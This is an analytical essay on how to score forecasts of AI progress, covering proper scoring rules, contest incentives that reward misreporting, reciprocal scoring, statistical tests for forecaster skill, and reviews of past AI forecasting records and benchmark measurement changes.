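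The choice of axis also affects the Baseline score, because the baseline is flat on the question's own axis. Suppose the range runs from 1 to 100 years ahead, with both ends closed. The baseline gives the event a 9% chance of happening by year 10 on a linear axis and a 50% chance on a logarithmic one. If the event happens in year 5, the same forecast scores about 73 points more on the linear axis, because the linear baseline has a lower density at that date than the logarithmic one. If it happens in year 60, the forecast scores about 51 points less on the linear axis.

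The axis hardly affects the difference between two forecasters' scores on the same question, so Peer scores barely change. But a high Baseline score on an AI date question may mostly reflect a poor baseline. On the puzzle question, the crowd's last median was July 2026, about eighteen months too late, yet its score was close to the maximum because it was compared with a flat forecast that ran to the end of the 22nd century.

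### When an open question yields a score

A Metaculus date question produces no score until it resolves. *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) opened on 23 August 2020, and as of February 2025 it was scheduled to close on 24 December 2199. In early December 2026, it had about 1,900 forecasters and an estimate of 15 April 2030, but it had not resolved, so none of the forecasters had a score on it. If the system arrives on the estimated date, the question will have been open for 5.4% of its scheduled life. Even a forecaster who had held the best possible forecast since 2020 would then get a Baseline score of only about 10.

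Spot scores avoid the shrinkage because they use only the forecast standing at one chosen moment. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) is a similar question about a less capable system. It opened on 18 January 2020, and its spot scoring time was two days later. The forecasts standing at that time will be scored without shrinkage, but only after the question resolves.

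Metaculus has also considered ranking people by their forecasts 10% of the way through each question's life. For a question scheduled to run until 2199, that point would come more than 17 years after it opened. Using 10% of the actual life instead would make the choice of forecast depend on the outcome, which would again make the score improper.

A scorer with a record of the forecasts can evaluate them before the question resolves. In February 2025, the crowd gave a 25% chance that the first general AI system would arrive by 10 October 2026. If no qualifying system had appeared by then, the Brier penalty for that date is 0.0625. Adding up the penalties for every date so far gives the censored CRPS. But the scorer has to choose which day's forecast to use without regard to what happened. By October 2025, the crowd's 25th percentile had moved to October 2028, so using that month's forecast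 would lower the crowd's penalty for the same date.

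## Prizes, delayed rewards and outcomes no one will score for years

Under a proper score, reporting true beliefs is the best strategy only for forecasters who want the best expected score. Many want something slightly different, such as a cash prize, a high leaderboard rank, or points that arrive while they still care about them. Each of these goals can lead forecasters to report something other than what they believe, even if the site has fixed in advance how much each day counts toward the score.

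### Winning and scoring well

*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple case in which two forecasters compete on one event. One thinks the event is 80% likely and the other 90%. If both report honestly, the 80% forecaster wins only if the event doesn't happen, which that forecaster thinks has a 20% chance. By reporting 95% instead, they would win if it does happen. This would worsen their expected Brier score by 0.0225, but that doesn't matter to someone who only wants to come first.

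In 2007, Lichtendahl and Winkler analysed this kind of contest as a game. As Witkowski and colleagues describe it, two forecasters report on a single event, and each one's reward combines a proper score with a bonus for beating the other. When they care about their rank, they typically report more extreme probabilities than they believe.

Suppose two forecasters both believe an event has a 60% chance of happening, and the prize depends only on rank. If they give the same report, they tie, and each has a 50% chance of the prize. If one goes slightly higher, that forecaster wins if the event happens, which is a 60% chance. The same incentive to go higher exists at every shared report below 100%. At 100%, a forecaster who goes lower wins only if the event doesn't happen, which is a 40% chance, so both end up reporting 100%.

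Sempere and Lawsen simulated a larger contest, with five questions and prizes for the top three. A perfect forecaster, who knew the exact distribution behind each question, competed against 30 others. By forecasting honestly, the perfect forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time, not far above the 9.7% each contestant would get by pure luck. Distorting one forecast raised this to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. Each figure came from 5,000 simulated contests, so the difference between one distortion and two could be chance, but the gain over honesty is too large to be chance. The incentive to distort a forecast was much weaker once the contest had about ten questions.

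Honest forecasters were still at a disadvantage with ten questions in another of their simulations, which used yes-or-no questions and 35 contestants. The best way to reach the top five was to pick the question nearest 50% and randomly forecast either 0% or 100% on it. Skilled forecasters who reported honestly came last of the four groups, behind even the unskilled ones.

Some contest winners have thought this way. Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict American college basketball games, modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who tried to maximise the chance of winning and favoured answers that few rivals were likely to give.

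Prizes also discourage people from sharing what they know. Metaculus once ran a tournament on AI progress with $50,000 in prizes, and after a first round with little discussion, the organisers required each participant to post at least three comments. One top-ten forecaster told Sempere and Lawsen about commenting less over time, especially in tournaments with cash prizes.

### Choosing the winner by lottery

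Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can make honesty the uniquely best strategy unless it chooses the winner partly at random. Their solution is a lottery in which better scores buy better odds. With n forecasters and a score between 0 and 1, such as 1 minus the Brier score, each forecaster's chance of winning is

1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others).

The forecasters' chances of winning always add up to 1. Forecasters can't change each other's scores, so each maximises their chance of winning by maximising their own expected score, which under a proper score means reporting honestly. Dividing each score by the total of all scores would also make the chances add up to 1, but the total depends on the outcome, so forecasters would again have an incentive to misreport.

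The drawback is that luck decides most of the result. Based on their Brier scores at year 3, Late would have a 51.6% chance of winning the prize and Early 48.4%. With 31 contestants, nobody's chance can exceed 2/31, or 6.5%, even if they are certain and right about everything and everyone else is certain and wrong.

For independent events, Witkowski and colleagues propose holding one draw per event and giving the prize to whoever wins the most draws. The best forecaster's chance of winning approaches 100% as the number of events grows, but slowly. If Late's edge over Early stayed the same, Late would need about 2,600 independent milestones to have a 95% chance of winning.

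*Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) describes competitions that allow small departures from honesty so that they need fewer events. One version gives each forecaster a chance of winning proportional to e^(η × total score), where η sets how strongly the score counts. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues, 2023) compares the two approaches. With n forecasters, the number of events needed to find a nearly optimal one grows with n log n under the original lottery and only with log n under the exponential one.

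That is a large reduction when there are many contestants, but a short AI record is still too short to pick a winner reliably. Setting η to 0.01 guarantees that reports on independent events stay within four percentage points of beliefs, but it also gives Late a 50.04% chance of beating Early on the five milestones, which makes the choice between them almost random.

### How many questions make ranking honest

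Most contests still give the prize to the highest score. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) prove in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that a forecaster who is far ahead can gain by moving towards the rivals' forecasts, however many questions there are. The common defence of these contests, that honesty is best in the long run, is therefore false in general.

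Suppose a leader faces nine independent questions and knows that one answer to each has a 90% chance, and the rivals, who know nothing, say 50% to everything. With honest forecasts, the leader wins if at least seven of the nine likely answers come true. Saying 70% instead of 90% lowers the leader's expected score, but the leader then needs only six correct answers, so the chance of winning rises from 94.7% to 99.2%.

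With 32 questions, the same hedge raises the leader's chance of winning from 99.92% to just over 99.999%. The incentive still exists, as the theorem implies, but few people would act on it, so the practical danger is greater in contests with fewer questions.

Monroe and colleagues also find that two evenly matched forecasters report closer to their beliefs as the number of questions grows, provided both think they have a reasonable chance of winning and are unsure enough about each other's reports. The largest gap between report and belief shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the number of questions, so halving it takes about sixteen times as many. But a long contest also separates a slightly better forecaster from a slightly worse one, and then these conditions no longer hold. With three or more good forecasters, each has to beat the best of the others, so the researchers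 expect exaggeration to help again.

### One bet on the pace of AI

These results assume independent questions, but many AI milestones depend on how fast the whole field moves. An example from Frongillo and colleagues fits this case well. Suppose a contest covers 20 milestones, and progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. Each milestone has a 75% chance of happening by the scoring date if progress is fast and a 25% chance if it is slow. Nobody knows which it will be, so the honest forecast for every milestone is 50%.

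An honest forecaster who gives each of 20 linked milestones a 50% chance competes with one rival who says 75% for all of them and another who says 25%. The honest forecaster has the best expected Brier score, 0.25 against 0.31 for each rival, but comes first only if between 8 and 12 milestones happen, which has a chance of about 10%. If the milestones were independent, each still with a 50% chance, the honest forecaster would win 74% of the time. As more linked milestones are added, the honest forecaster's chance of winning falls towards zero.

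A contestant who wants the prize should therefore pick a pace of AI progress and make every forecast fit it. A bold winner's twenty forecasts will look impressive because they all lean the right way, but together they were a single bet on that pace. Paleka and colleagues warn of the same problem when developers compare many AI forecasters, since the top scorer may just have made the lucky bet. They recommend testing over several separate periods, with a new forecasting date for each, so that one hidden variable can't determine all the results. They think it unclear whether the language models of 2025 were consistent enough to make such bets.

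The simple lottery of Witkowski and colleagues gives forecasters an incentive to report honestly however the events are linked, but luck still mostly decides the winner. The guarantee for the exponential lottery weakens as the links get stronger. Frongillo and colleagues show that if each event depends strongly on up to b events, the number of events needed grows with b². Even with b = 1 and 31 contestants, their formula gives about 313,000 events to be 90% sure of choosing someone within 0.1 of the best expected score. This is a worst-case bound, so the real number is probably much lower. But the bound also requires that all the other outcomes together barely change the probability of any one event, and a shared pace of progress violates that condition.

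### When a yes pays sooner than a no

The timing of a reward can distort forecasts even without a contest. Sempere and Lawsen quote a forecaster on the site Foretell who was asked whether the US government would file an antitrust suit against Apple, Amazon or Facebook by January 2025. A "yes" would soon bring a lot of points, but a "no" was likely to take five years, and the forecaster wrote, "I wouldn't care about my Foretell predictions then."

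The size of the distortion depends on how much less a late point is worth. Let b be the forecaster's belief that the event will happen, and let d be the value of a point that arrives with a "no", compared with one that arrives with a "yes". The Brier penalty after a "no" then counts only d times as much to the forecaster. Questions that close early shrink that penalty in the same way, so the best report p has the same form, with d in place of the share of the question's life:

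p = b / (b + (1 − b)d).

For a belief of 20%, with a "yes" that pays almost at once and a "no" that pays in five years, the best reports are:

| Value of a point one year later | Value of a point five years later (d) | Best report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20% |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 24% |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 30% |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 43% |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 89% |
| 0 | 0 | 100% |

The effect is smaller when a "yes" could also be years away. Late gives milestone D a 23% chance of happening by year 3, spread over the three years. If each year's delay cuts the value of a point by a fifth, Late does best by reporting 30% instead of 23%.

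Paying everyone at the scheduled deadline, whichever way the question resolves, removes the incentive to lean toward "yes" for an earlier reward, because forecasters then discount both outcomes equally. The drawback is that people who discount the future heavily have little reason to forecast carefully. Giving each day a fixed weight doesn't remove the incentive, because the points for a "yes" still arrive first.

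### When the event would make the reward worthless

For some milestones, forecasters instead have an incentive to report too low a probability. If an AI disaster killed everyone, nobody would collect a reward for having predicted it. If a point is worth v times as much when the event happens as when it doesn't, the best report multiplies the forecaster's odds by v. Someone who thinks the event has a 10% chance, and for whom points would be worth a tenth as much after it, does best to report about 1%. If v is zero, the best report is zero, however worried the forecaster is.

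Prizes can distort forecasts of good events as well as disasters. A forecaster who expects advanced AI to make everyone rich may expect prize money to matter less once that AI arrives. If it would matter half as much, someone who believes the chance of arrival is 50% would report 33%. Paying at a fixed date doesn't help, because the money would still be worth less to them if advanced AI had arrived.

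### Easy questions and borrowed forecasts

Forecasters can also improve their average scores by choosing which questions to answer. Sempere and Lawsen show that someone with an average Brier score of p(1 − p) should answer only questions whose probability is below p or above 1 − p. Late's average at year 3 was 0.112, so Late should skip any new question with a probability between 13% and 87%, even if Late knows that probability exactly. A forecast between 34% and 66% would worsen Late's average whatever happened. Questions about remote AI milestones would be ideal for this strategy, because nearly everyone scores close to zero on them.

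Scoring forecasters by their average lead over the crowd changes which questions are attractive, but still gives them a reason to skip some. If the crowd says 5% and a forecaster knows the event won't happen, saying 0% beats the crowd's Brier score by only 0.0025. Sempere and Lawsen put a good forecaster's average lead at 0.05 or more, so this perfect forecast would lower it. To remove the reason to skip questions, a site can require everyone to answer every question, use the crowd's forecast for any question a forecaster skips, or add up the leads instead of averaging them.

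But adding them up creates a reason to copy. If the site compares each forecaster's Brier score with the average of everyone else's scores, someone who submits the crowd's average forecast can't score worse than that average. For milestone D, the average of Early's 65% and Late's 23% is 44%. At year 3 this scores 0.192, while Early's and Late's own scores average 0.235. The copier's lead of 0.044 would have been the same if D had happened. Over all five milestones, someone who knew nothing about AI could have scored 0.110 by copying the average, which is better than Late's 0.112 and Early's 0.145.

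One of the two researchers, a top-50 forecaster on Metaculus at the time, thought a new user could reach the top 100 within a few months by copying the crowd's forecast on every question. Copying does some harm because people who copy many forecasts seldom update them, and their outdated forecasts make the crowd's forecast slower to reflect news.

AI forecasters can also copy other people's forecasts. The benchmark ForecastBench has scored models on unresolved questions against the human crowd's forecast, so a model that looks up that forecast can get a perfect score. Paleka and colleagues suggest openly giving models the crowd's forecast and measuring how much they improve on it, which is possible only once the outcomes are known.

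### Scoring against another group's forecast

For some questions, waiting for the outcome isn't practical. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) argues that ordinary forecasting tournaments work badly for extreme risks, partly because feedback on accuracy is slow, and proposes also scoring people on how well they predict each other's judgements. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) sets out the method. The organiser recruits forecasters with strong records, splits them into two separate groups, and rewards each person for being close to the other group's median. The reward can arrive within weeks, so neither a long delay nor a disaster can change its value.

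The method relies on teams expecting each other to strive for accuracy, which makes the most accurate answer the natural point of agreement, as Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains. But teams could also agree on a less accurate answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who win a prize if they all give the same estimate of deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could agree on zero without doing any work, on 100 million after a quick search, or on 500 million after serious modelling, and in each case nobody would gain by being the only one to change their estimate. If everyone knows that at least one of them always does the serious work, and that such work leads to the same answer, only agreement on 500 million remains stable.

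The study tested the method on ten questions that resolved within four weeks, on topics such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. It randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. One group competed for prizes for accuracy, another competed for prizes for forecasting close to a panel of superforecasters, and a control group was entered in a random prize draw. A separate group of 17 superforecasters also answered the questions. The table gives each group's median error on a standardised scale, where lower is better.

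| Group | Error of the median forecast | Error of all five percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| Random prizes | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Prizes for matching the panel | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Prizes for accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On median forecasts, people who tried to match the panel did about as well as those who tried to match reality, and both groups did better than the control group. When all five percentiles were scored, the group trying to match reality did slightly but significantly better (p = 0.03). This result is hard to interpret because the score used the squared distance from each percentile to the outcome. Forecasters could get their best expected score by giving their mean for all five percentiles, so the measure penalises them for reporting their uncertainty.

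The accuracy group also had a ranking prize, $100 for each of the five best forecasters, so the experiment did not compare reciprocal scoring with a payment rule under which forecasters expect to earn the most by reporting what they believe. More importantly, all the questions were short-term, and superforecasters were likely to be good at them. The results show that people will work to match a competent panel, but they are much weaker evidence that such a panel would be right about AI in 2040.

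Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for matching the panel even when the panel is wrong. Suppose a forecaster thinks a milestone is four years away but expects the panel to say ten. If the only reward is for closeness to the panel, the best report is ten. In Karger and colleagues' model, forecasters also care about the truth for its own sake, and one who cares equally about truth and closeness would report seven. Todd found that almost everyone underestimated recent AI progress, so anyone who expected that progress and reported it would have lost points under this method.

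The same applies to private information. Karger and colleagues suggest large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of discovering a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. That chance is higher if they read the same sources, because they then tend to miss the same things. To stop friends on opposite teams from agreeing on answers in advance, Karger and colleagues also suggest keeping the teams anonymous or using more than two teams.

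They then had two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters predict each other's estimates of how various policies would affect COVID-19 deaths in the United States. The forecasts converged, and the researchers argue that the resulting recommendations hold up well in hindsight. The convergence by itself is poor evidence of accuracy, since each team was trying to match the other's estimates.

### A prediction about a panel, reported as a probability

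The Forecasting Research Institute had a related difficulty with LEAP, its regular survey of AI experts. One question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of the panel would choose each description at the end of that year. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress. The institute's report originally presented this predicted share of the panel as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

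An expert's probability of rapid progress can be very different from the share of the panel they expect to choose "rapid". Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance. If it happens, the expert expects 80% of the panel to recognise it, and if it doesn't, the expert expects 10% to choose "rapid" anyway. The expected share is then 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 10% = 17%. The institute scores the question by squared error, so the expert's best answer is 17% rather than 10%.

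A reader also can't tell from the answer how likely the expert thinks rapid progress is. 23% is the right answer both for an expert who gives rapid progress a 23% chance and expects the panel to be unanimous and correct, and for one who is sure progress won't be rapid but expects 23% of the panel to say it was.

After two readers pointed out the problem, the institute corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The correction doesn't change the data, and some experts may have answered the simpler question. At least one respondent, a superforecaster, said he had misread the survey's question.

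The institute chose the complicated wording partly because people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, while a question about the panel's votes will still have a definite answer. Karger, who replied for the institute, also argued that the wording separates stubborn experts' own views from what they expect their colleagues to conclude. He added that the error did not greatly affect the report's main findings. It concerned only one of 18 questions.

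Unlike the groups in reciprocal scoring, the LEAP panel will vote after seeing what happened, so its members have a better chance of agreeing on the truth. But the vote isn't until 2030, and the survey still needs a separate question to learn what each expert believes. Asking experts for both a prediction of the vote and their own probability would give the institute a forecast it can score and readers a probability they can use.

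## How much a record of AI forecasts can show

Even with honest forecasts and a proper score, one forecaster can beat another by luck. On the censored CRPS at year 3, Late's average penalty was 0.233 and Early's was 0.324, over only five milestones. To check a lead like this, a scorer first subtracts Late's penalty from Early's on each milestone. The differences are −0.23 on A, −0.08 on B, 0.11 on C, 0.48 on D and 0.17 on E. They average 0.09 in Late's favour, with a standard deviation of 0.27.

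Dividing 0.27 by √5 gives a standard error of 0.12, so the lead is smaller than one standard error. If the two forecasters were equally good and the milestones independent, one would lead the other by at least this much about half the time. With the same average lead and spread, Late would need about 36 independent milestones to reach the conventional 5% significance threshold.

Pairing two forecasters' scores on each milestone usually makes the test more sensitive, because some milestones surprise everyone. If both forecasters score badly on the same surprise, the difference between their scores may still be small. Someone who compared their separate averages would count that surprise as noise in both.

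### The Diebold–Mariano test

In 1995, the economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published a version of this test for forecasts that follow each other in time, such as monthly forecasts of inflation. With d̄ as the average of n score differences, the statistic is

DM = d̄ / √(V/n), where V = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + … + γₕ₋₁).

Here γ₀ is the variance of the differences, γₖ is the covariance between differences k steps apart, and h is how many steps ahead the forecasts are made. Monthly forecasts of inflation a year ahead overlap, so one oil shock can cause errors in twelve in a row. The covariances account for this. A value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. Without the covariances, the calculation is nearly the same as the one for Early and Late.

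The test works with any score, and neither forecaster has to be unbiased. It assumes that the expected difference between their scores stays the same throughout the record, and that differences far apart in time are nearly unrelated. In short records it finds significant leads too often, and Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold published a correction for this in 1997.

It is hard to tell from a record of AI forecasts which forecaster is better. A forecaster who leads while progress is slow may trail once it speeds up. Milestones arrive at irregular intervals, and their timings are related because they all depend on the overall pace of AI progress. Daily scores can also make a record look much longer than it is. A question scored every day for a year yields 365 score differences between two forecasters but only one outcome, so the scorer should combine them into one difference per question before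 running any statistical test.

A lead that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove that two teams are equally good. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI bots by 0.26 points per question, with p = 0.935. Two equally good teams would produce a gap at least that large 93.5% of the time. That p-value implies a standard error of roughly 3 points, so a true lead of 6 points for either side is still plausible. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

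It is also a mistake to infer a trend from which results are statistically significant. *AI forecasting in 2026* lists the professionals' lead as 11.3 points in the third quarter of 2024 (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 21.8) and 8.9 in the fourth (−1 to 18.8). Only the first is significant, but the two intervals overlap heavily.

When many forecasters are tested, some will pass a significance test by luck. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) examined ForecastBench, which had tested 527 forecasters against the market price they were given. If all 527 had been as good as the price, about 13 would have beaten it significantly at the two-sided 5% level. A simple correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so a forecaster would need a p-value below about 0.0001. After allowing for the number of tests, Dominus found that none had beaten the price.

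### Forty milestones that count as three

All these calculations get worse when milestones share causes. Let each score difference have variance σ², and let every pair have correlation ρ. The sum of n differences then has n variances and n(n − 1) covariances in it, so the variance of their average is

(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

An average of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent differences would have the same variance. For 40 milestones and a correlation of 0.3, that is 40/12.7, or about 3 independent differences.

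| Milestones | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 40 | 13.6 | 8.2 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| No limit | 20 | 10 | 3.3 |

The last row is 1/ρ. Going from 40 milestones to 100 adds almost nothing when the correlation is 0.3.

The correlation that matters is between the score differences on different milestones, and it depends on what the forecasters disagree about. If they agree on the pace of AI but disagree on which milestones come first, their score differences may be nearly independent, even when milestones arrive close together. But if they disagree about the pace, nearly every difference favors the same forecaster. Early and Late disagree mostly about pace, so even their five milestones probably provide less evidence than five independent ones would.

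Ignoring the links between milestones can make a chance difference between forecasters look like strong evidence. In the contest with 20 linked milestones, one forecaster says 75% to everything and the other says 25%, and their expected Brier scores are identical. But an ordinary paired test on the 20 score differences gives a significant difference whenever at least 15 milestones happen or at most 5 do. The chance of that is 62%, when it should be 5%.

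The scorer can't detect the problem from the record itself, because a shared cause that pushes all the differences in one direction looks exactly like a steady lead. The Diebold–Mariano covariances don't help, because the scorer measures them around the record's own average, which already includes the shared push. Estimating that push takes several separate periods, some fast and some slow, and AI forecasting has hardly existed long enough to cover them. A cruder precaution is to treat all the milestones that one model release achieved as a single observation and check whether the lead remains when that observation is removed.

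### Metaculus up to 2023

The older records come from a period that now looks quite different. In 2019, the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned forecasts of AI progress from Metaculus. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed only the 69 of 111 questions that had resolved unambiguously by June 2023.

Leaving out the unresolved questions probably did less harm than it would have with questions that ask when something will happen. Most of these questions asked for a quantity by a set day, such as the best score on a benchmark or the number of papers in a field, so whether one had resolved depended mainly on its due date. The results still lean towards short horizons, and most of the questions came due before the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 or soon after.

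Prieto used the log score of Metaculus's weighted forecast when each question closed. A flat forecast over the question's range scores zero. The average was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on the site, and about 70% of the forecasts beat the flat one. The comparison with the rest of the site is unreliable, because a flat forecast is easier to beat when the question's writer chose a very wide range.

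To see whether the forecasts erred in a particular direction, Prieto checked where each outcome fell in its forecast distribution. If forecasts are sound, outcomes land equally often in every tenth of the distribution. He found no evidence of bias across all the questions together, but the results differed by category. Progress on benchmarks was faster than forecast, while growth in computing power and paper counts was slower. Economic indicators were also slightly lower than forecast, but chance could explain the difference.

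So opposite errors had cancelled out, and the conclusion depends on which categories count as AI progress. Prieto doubted some of them. One set of questions used a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run numerical simulations, and paper counts over six months may reflect conference deadlines more than growth in the field. Someone who kept only the benchmarks would conclude that forecasters had underestimated AI progress.

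The misses were often large. When a forecast was too optimistic, the outcome fell below the 10th percentile more often than between the 10th and the 50th, although with well-calibrated forecasts it would fall in the second range four times as often as in the first. The differences between benchmarks and the other categories were significant in a regression (p < 0.01), but the regression assumes the questions are independent, and one strong model can set several records at once.

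Metaculus published its own AI record the same year, with 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 numerical ones. That record also included only resolved questions. The scores are averages over the time each question was open, and the CRPS is calculated on a range scaled to length 1.

| Forecast (lower is better) | Brier score, yes-or-no | CRPS, numerical |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd median | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Weighted forecast | 0.182 | 0.103 |
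| Know-nothing baseline | 0.25 | 0.172 |

The weighted forecast gives more influence to people with good records and pushes the result towards the extremes. It did better than the crowd median on the yes-or-no questions and slightly worse on the numerical ones. One of the analysts added that the median also did better on the log score for numerical questions, mainly because that score penalizes overconfidence more heavily. The choice of questions also affected the results. An earlier critique used a smaller set, on which the crowd scored 0.237, and called the results near chance.

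Metaculus replied with a simulation in which each of the 64 yes-or-no questions resolved independently, with the probability the crowd had given it. A perfectly calibrated crowd would have scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. The score is therefore compatible with good calibration, but a forecaster who says 50% to everything is also well calibrated if about half the questions resolve yes. The simulation also depends on the assumption of independence. A correlation of just 0.02 between the question scores would make the spread of the average score 50% wider.

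Both analyses compare forecasts with an uninformed baseline. Extending last year's trend would have been a harder baseline to beat, and might well have been a better test of skill on benchmark questions.

### What the later records found

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* gives the first large set of later results. It covers 38 short-term questions that were forecast in 2022 and resolved by mid-2025, though the tournament was mainly about much more distant risks. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, but both groups underestimated AI progress.

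According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, experts had given probabilities of 21%, 25% and 44% to the results that language models achieved on three benchmarks, and superforecasters had given 9%, 7% and 20%. If the benchmarks were independent, the experts' probability for all three results together would be about 17 times the superforecasters'. But much the same advances in language models raised all three scores. If the three results were in effect one event, the ratio would be more like two or three, which is weak evidence that the experts understood AI better.

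A survey of 421 people then covered 2025 alone. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results at the end of the year:

| Question | At the time of forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
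| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Revenue of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

All the deadlines had passed, so censoring wasn't an issue. However, one question, on whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, was dropped because OpenAI abolished the category. The RE-Bench result is also less certain than it looks, because testers hadn't run some of the strongest models on the benchmark and only five of its seven tasks counted.

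These forecasters were close on several benchmarks and far too low on revenue, nearly the reverse of Prieto's pattern. They were a different group, mostly early in their careers and expecting very advanced AI soon. Within the survey, though, people who expected it by 2030 scored no better on benchmarks than those who expected it later (p = 0.39).

The size of an error depends on the measure here too. The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 7 points too high. Measured from the 71.7% that OpenAI's o3 model had just reached, the predicted gain was 77% too large. Some respondents were still working from the earlier record of 55%, and measured from there the predicted gain was 27% too large.

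About a third of the respondents also gave 80% intervals. Only 58% of the revenue intervals contained the answer, compared with 70% to 87% for the other questions in the table. All 111 revenue intervals concern the same number, so they provide less evidence of overconfidence about revenue than 111 intervals for different numbers would.

### Todd's review and the LEAP panel

Todd concludes that almost everyone underestimated AI, partly from forecasts for LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which he joined in August 2025. He forecast that AI would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test, by the end of 2026. That was well above the average forecast for experts, superforecasters and the public, but AI reached 53% by the end of 2025. Most forecasters expected AI to manage three-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and it did so in April.

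He checked whether each result was above or below the forecast and, for his own forecasts, whether it fell inside his interval, rather than using a proper score. For three of his five LEAP forecasts, the result fell inside the interval, and the other two forecasts were much too slow. If those were 80% intervals and the questions were independent, two or more misses would happen 26% of the time by chance. But the two misses, on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, aren't independent, because the same models raised both scores. Two of the three hits, on task length and revenue, were provisional because their deadlines were still two months away.

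There is more evidence for the wider verdict. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve an unsolved mathematics problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. If the solution holds up, the median forecast was more than 27 years too late, and the wait it predicted was about 17 times the actual one. That is a large error on any reasonable scale. But this is only one milestone, and Todd himself gave it only a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

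Choosing different forecasters can reverse the result. The AI Forecast Ledger tracks the "loudest" public predictions, and four of the five settled so far were too early, including one that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Todd also thinks company leaders were too optimistic, but only slightly, because what they expected in six months took six to eighteen. A yes-or-no grade counts any such delay as a miss. The 2025 survey is another exception to "almost everyone", at least on benchmarks. Todd's result depends on what goes into the average, as does the pace that the AI Futures Project calculated for AI 2027.

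LEAP's later waves mostly add forecasts that nobody can score yet. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found that experts and superforecasters had raised their expectations of AI's impact over the previous nine months. The increase is consistent with their earlier forecasts having been too low, but it doesn't measure accuracy. Scorers should keep the 2025 answers separate from the revised ones, so that the panel isn't credited with predicting developments it already knew about when it revised its answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that both groups think a major AI-driven harm event is more likely than not by 2050. Unless the event happens early, questions like that can't be included in accuracy figures for years.

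### When the measuring instrument changes

So far we have treated the date of each milestone as a fact that the scorer can look up. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited the public measurements behind such dates, using 62 AI systems and records up to August 2026. Benchmarks change versions, testers change how they run them, and many of the numbers come from a single source.

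METR's time horizon is the clearest case. Among the seven systems with results on both version 1.0 and version 1.1, differences in horizon on a logarithmic scale were about 1.21 times as large on version 1.1 (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.39). If one system's horizon was twice another's on version 1.0, it was about 2.3 times as long on version 1.1.

Suppose the horizon doubles every seven months on the old version, and both versions put today's best model at one hour. A 16-hour horizon is then 28 months away on the old version and about 23 on the new one, with an uncertainty range of 20 to 27. The forecast date moves about five months earlier without any change in the models. Seven systems are too few to measure this difference precisely, and Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% change in slope would take about 31 systems.

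The answer to a forecasting question can also depend on who runs the test and whether the test changes. OpenAI measured o3 at about 25% on FrontierMath, while the best figure from Epoch AI's tests was closer to 19%, so a question about the first model to reach 20% would have had a different answer depending on whose score counted. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, halfway through the year that people were forecasting.

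FrontierMath has also changed. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, an update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems. If all those errors had made correct answers count as wrong, a perfect model could have scored only 58% before the update. Other kinds of error would matter less, but a 2025 forecast of when AI would reach 90% may have been about a test on which that score was impossible. Todd's forecast of 32% is too low on either reading, but his claim that AI reached his 2030 level more than three years early is less certain.

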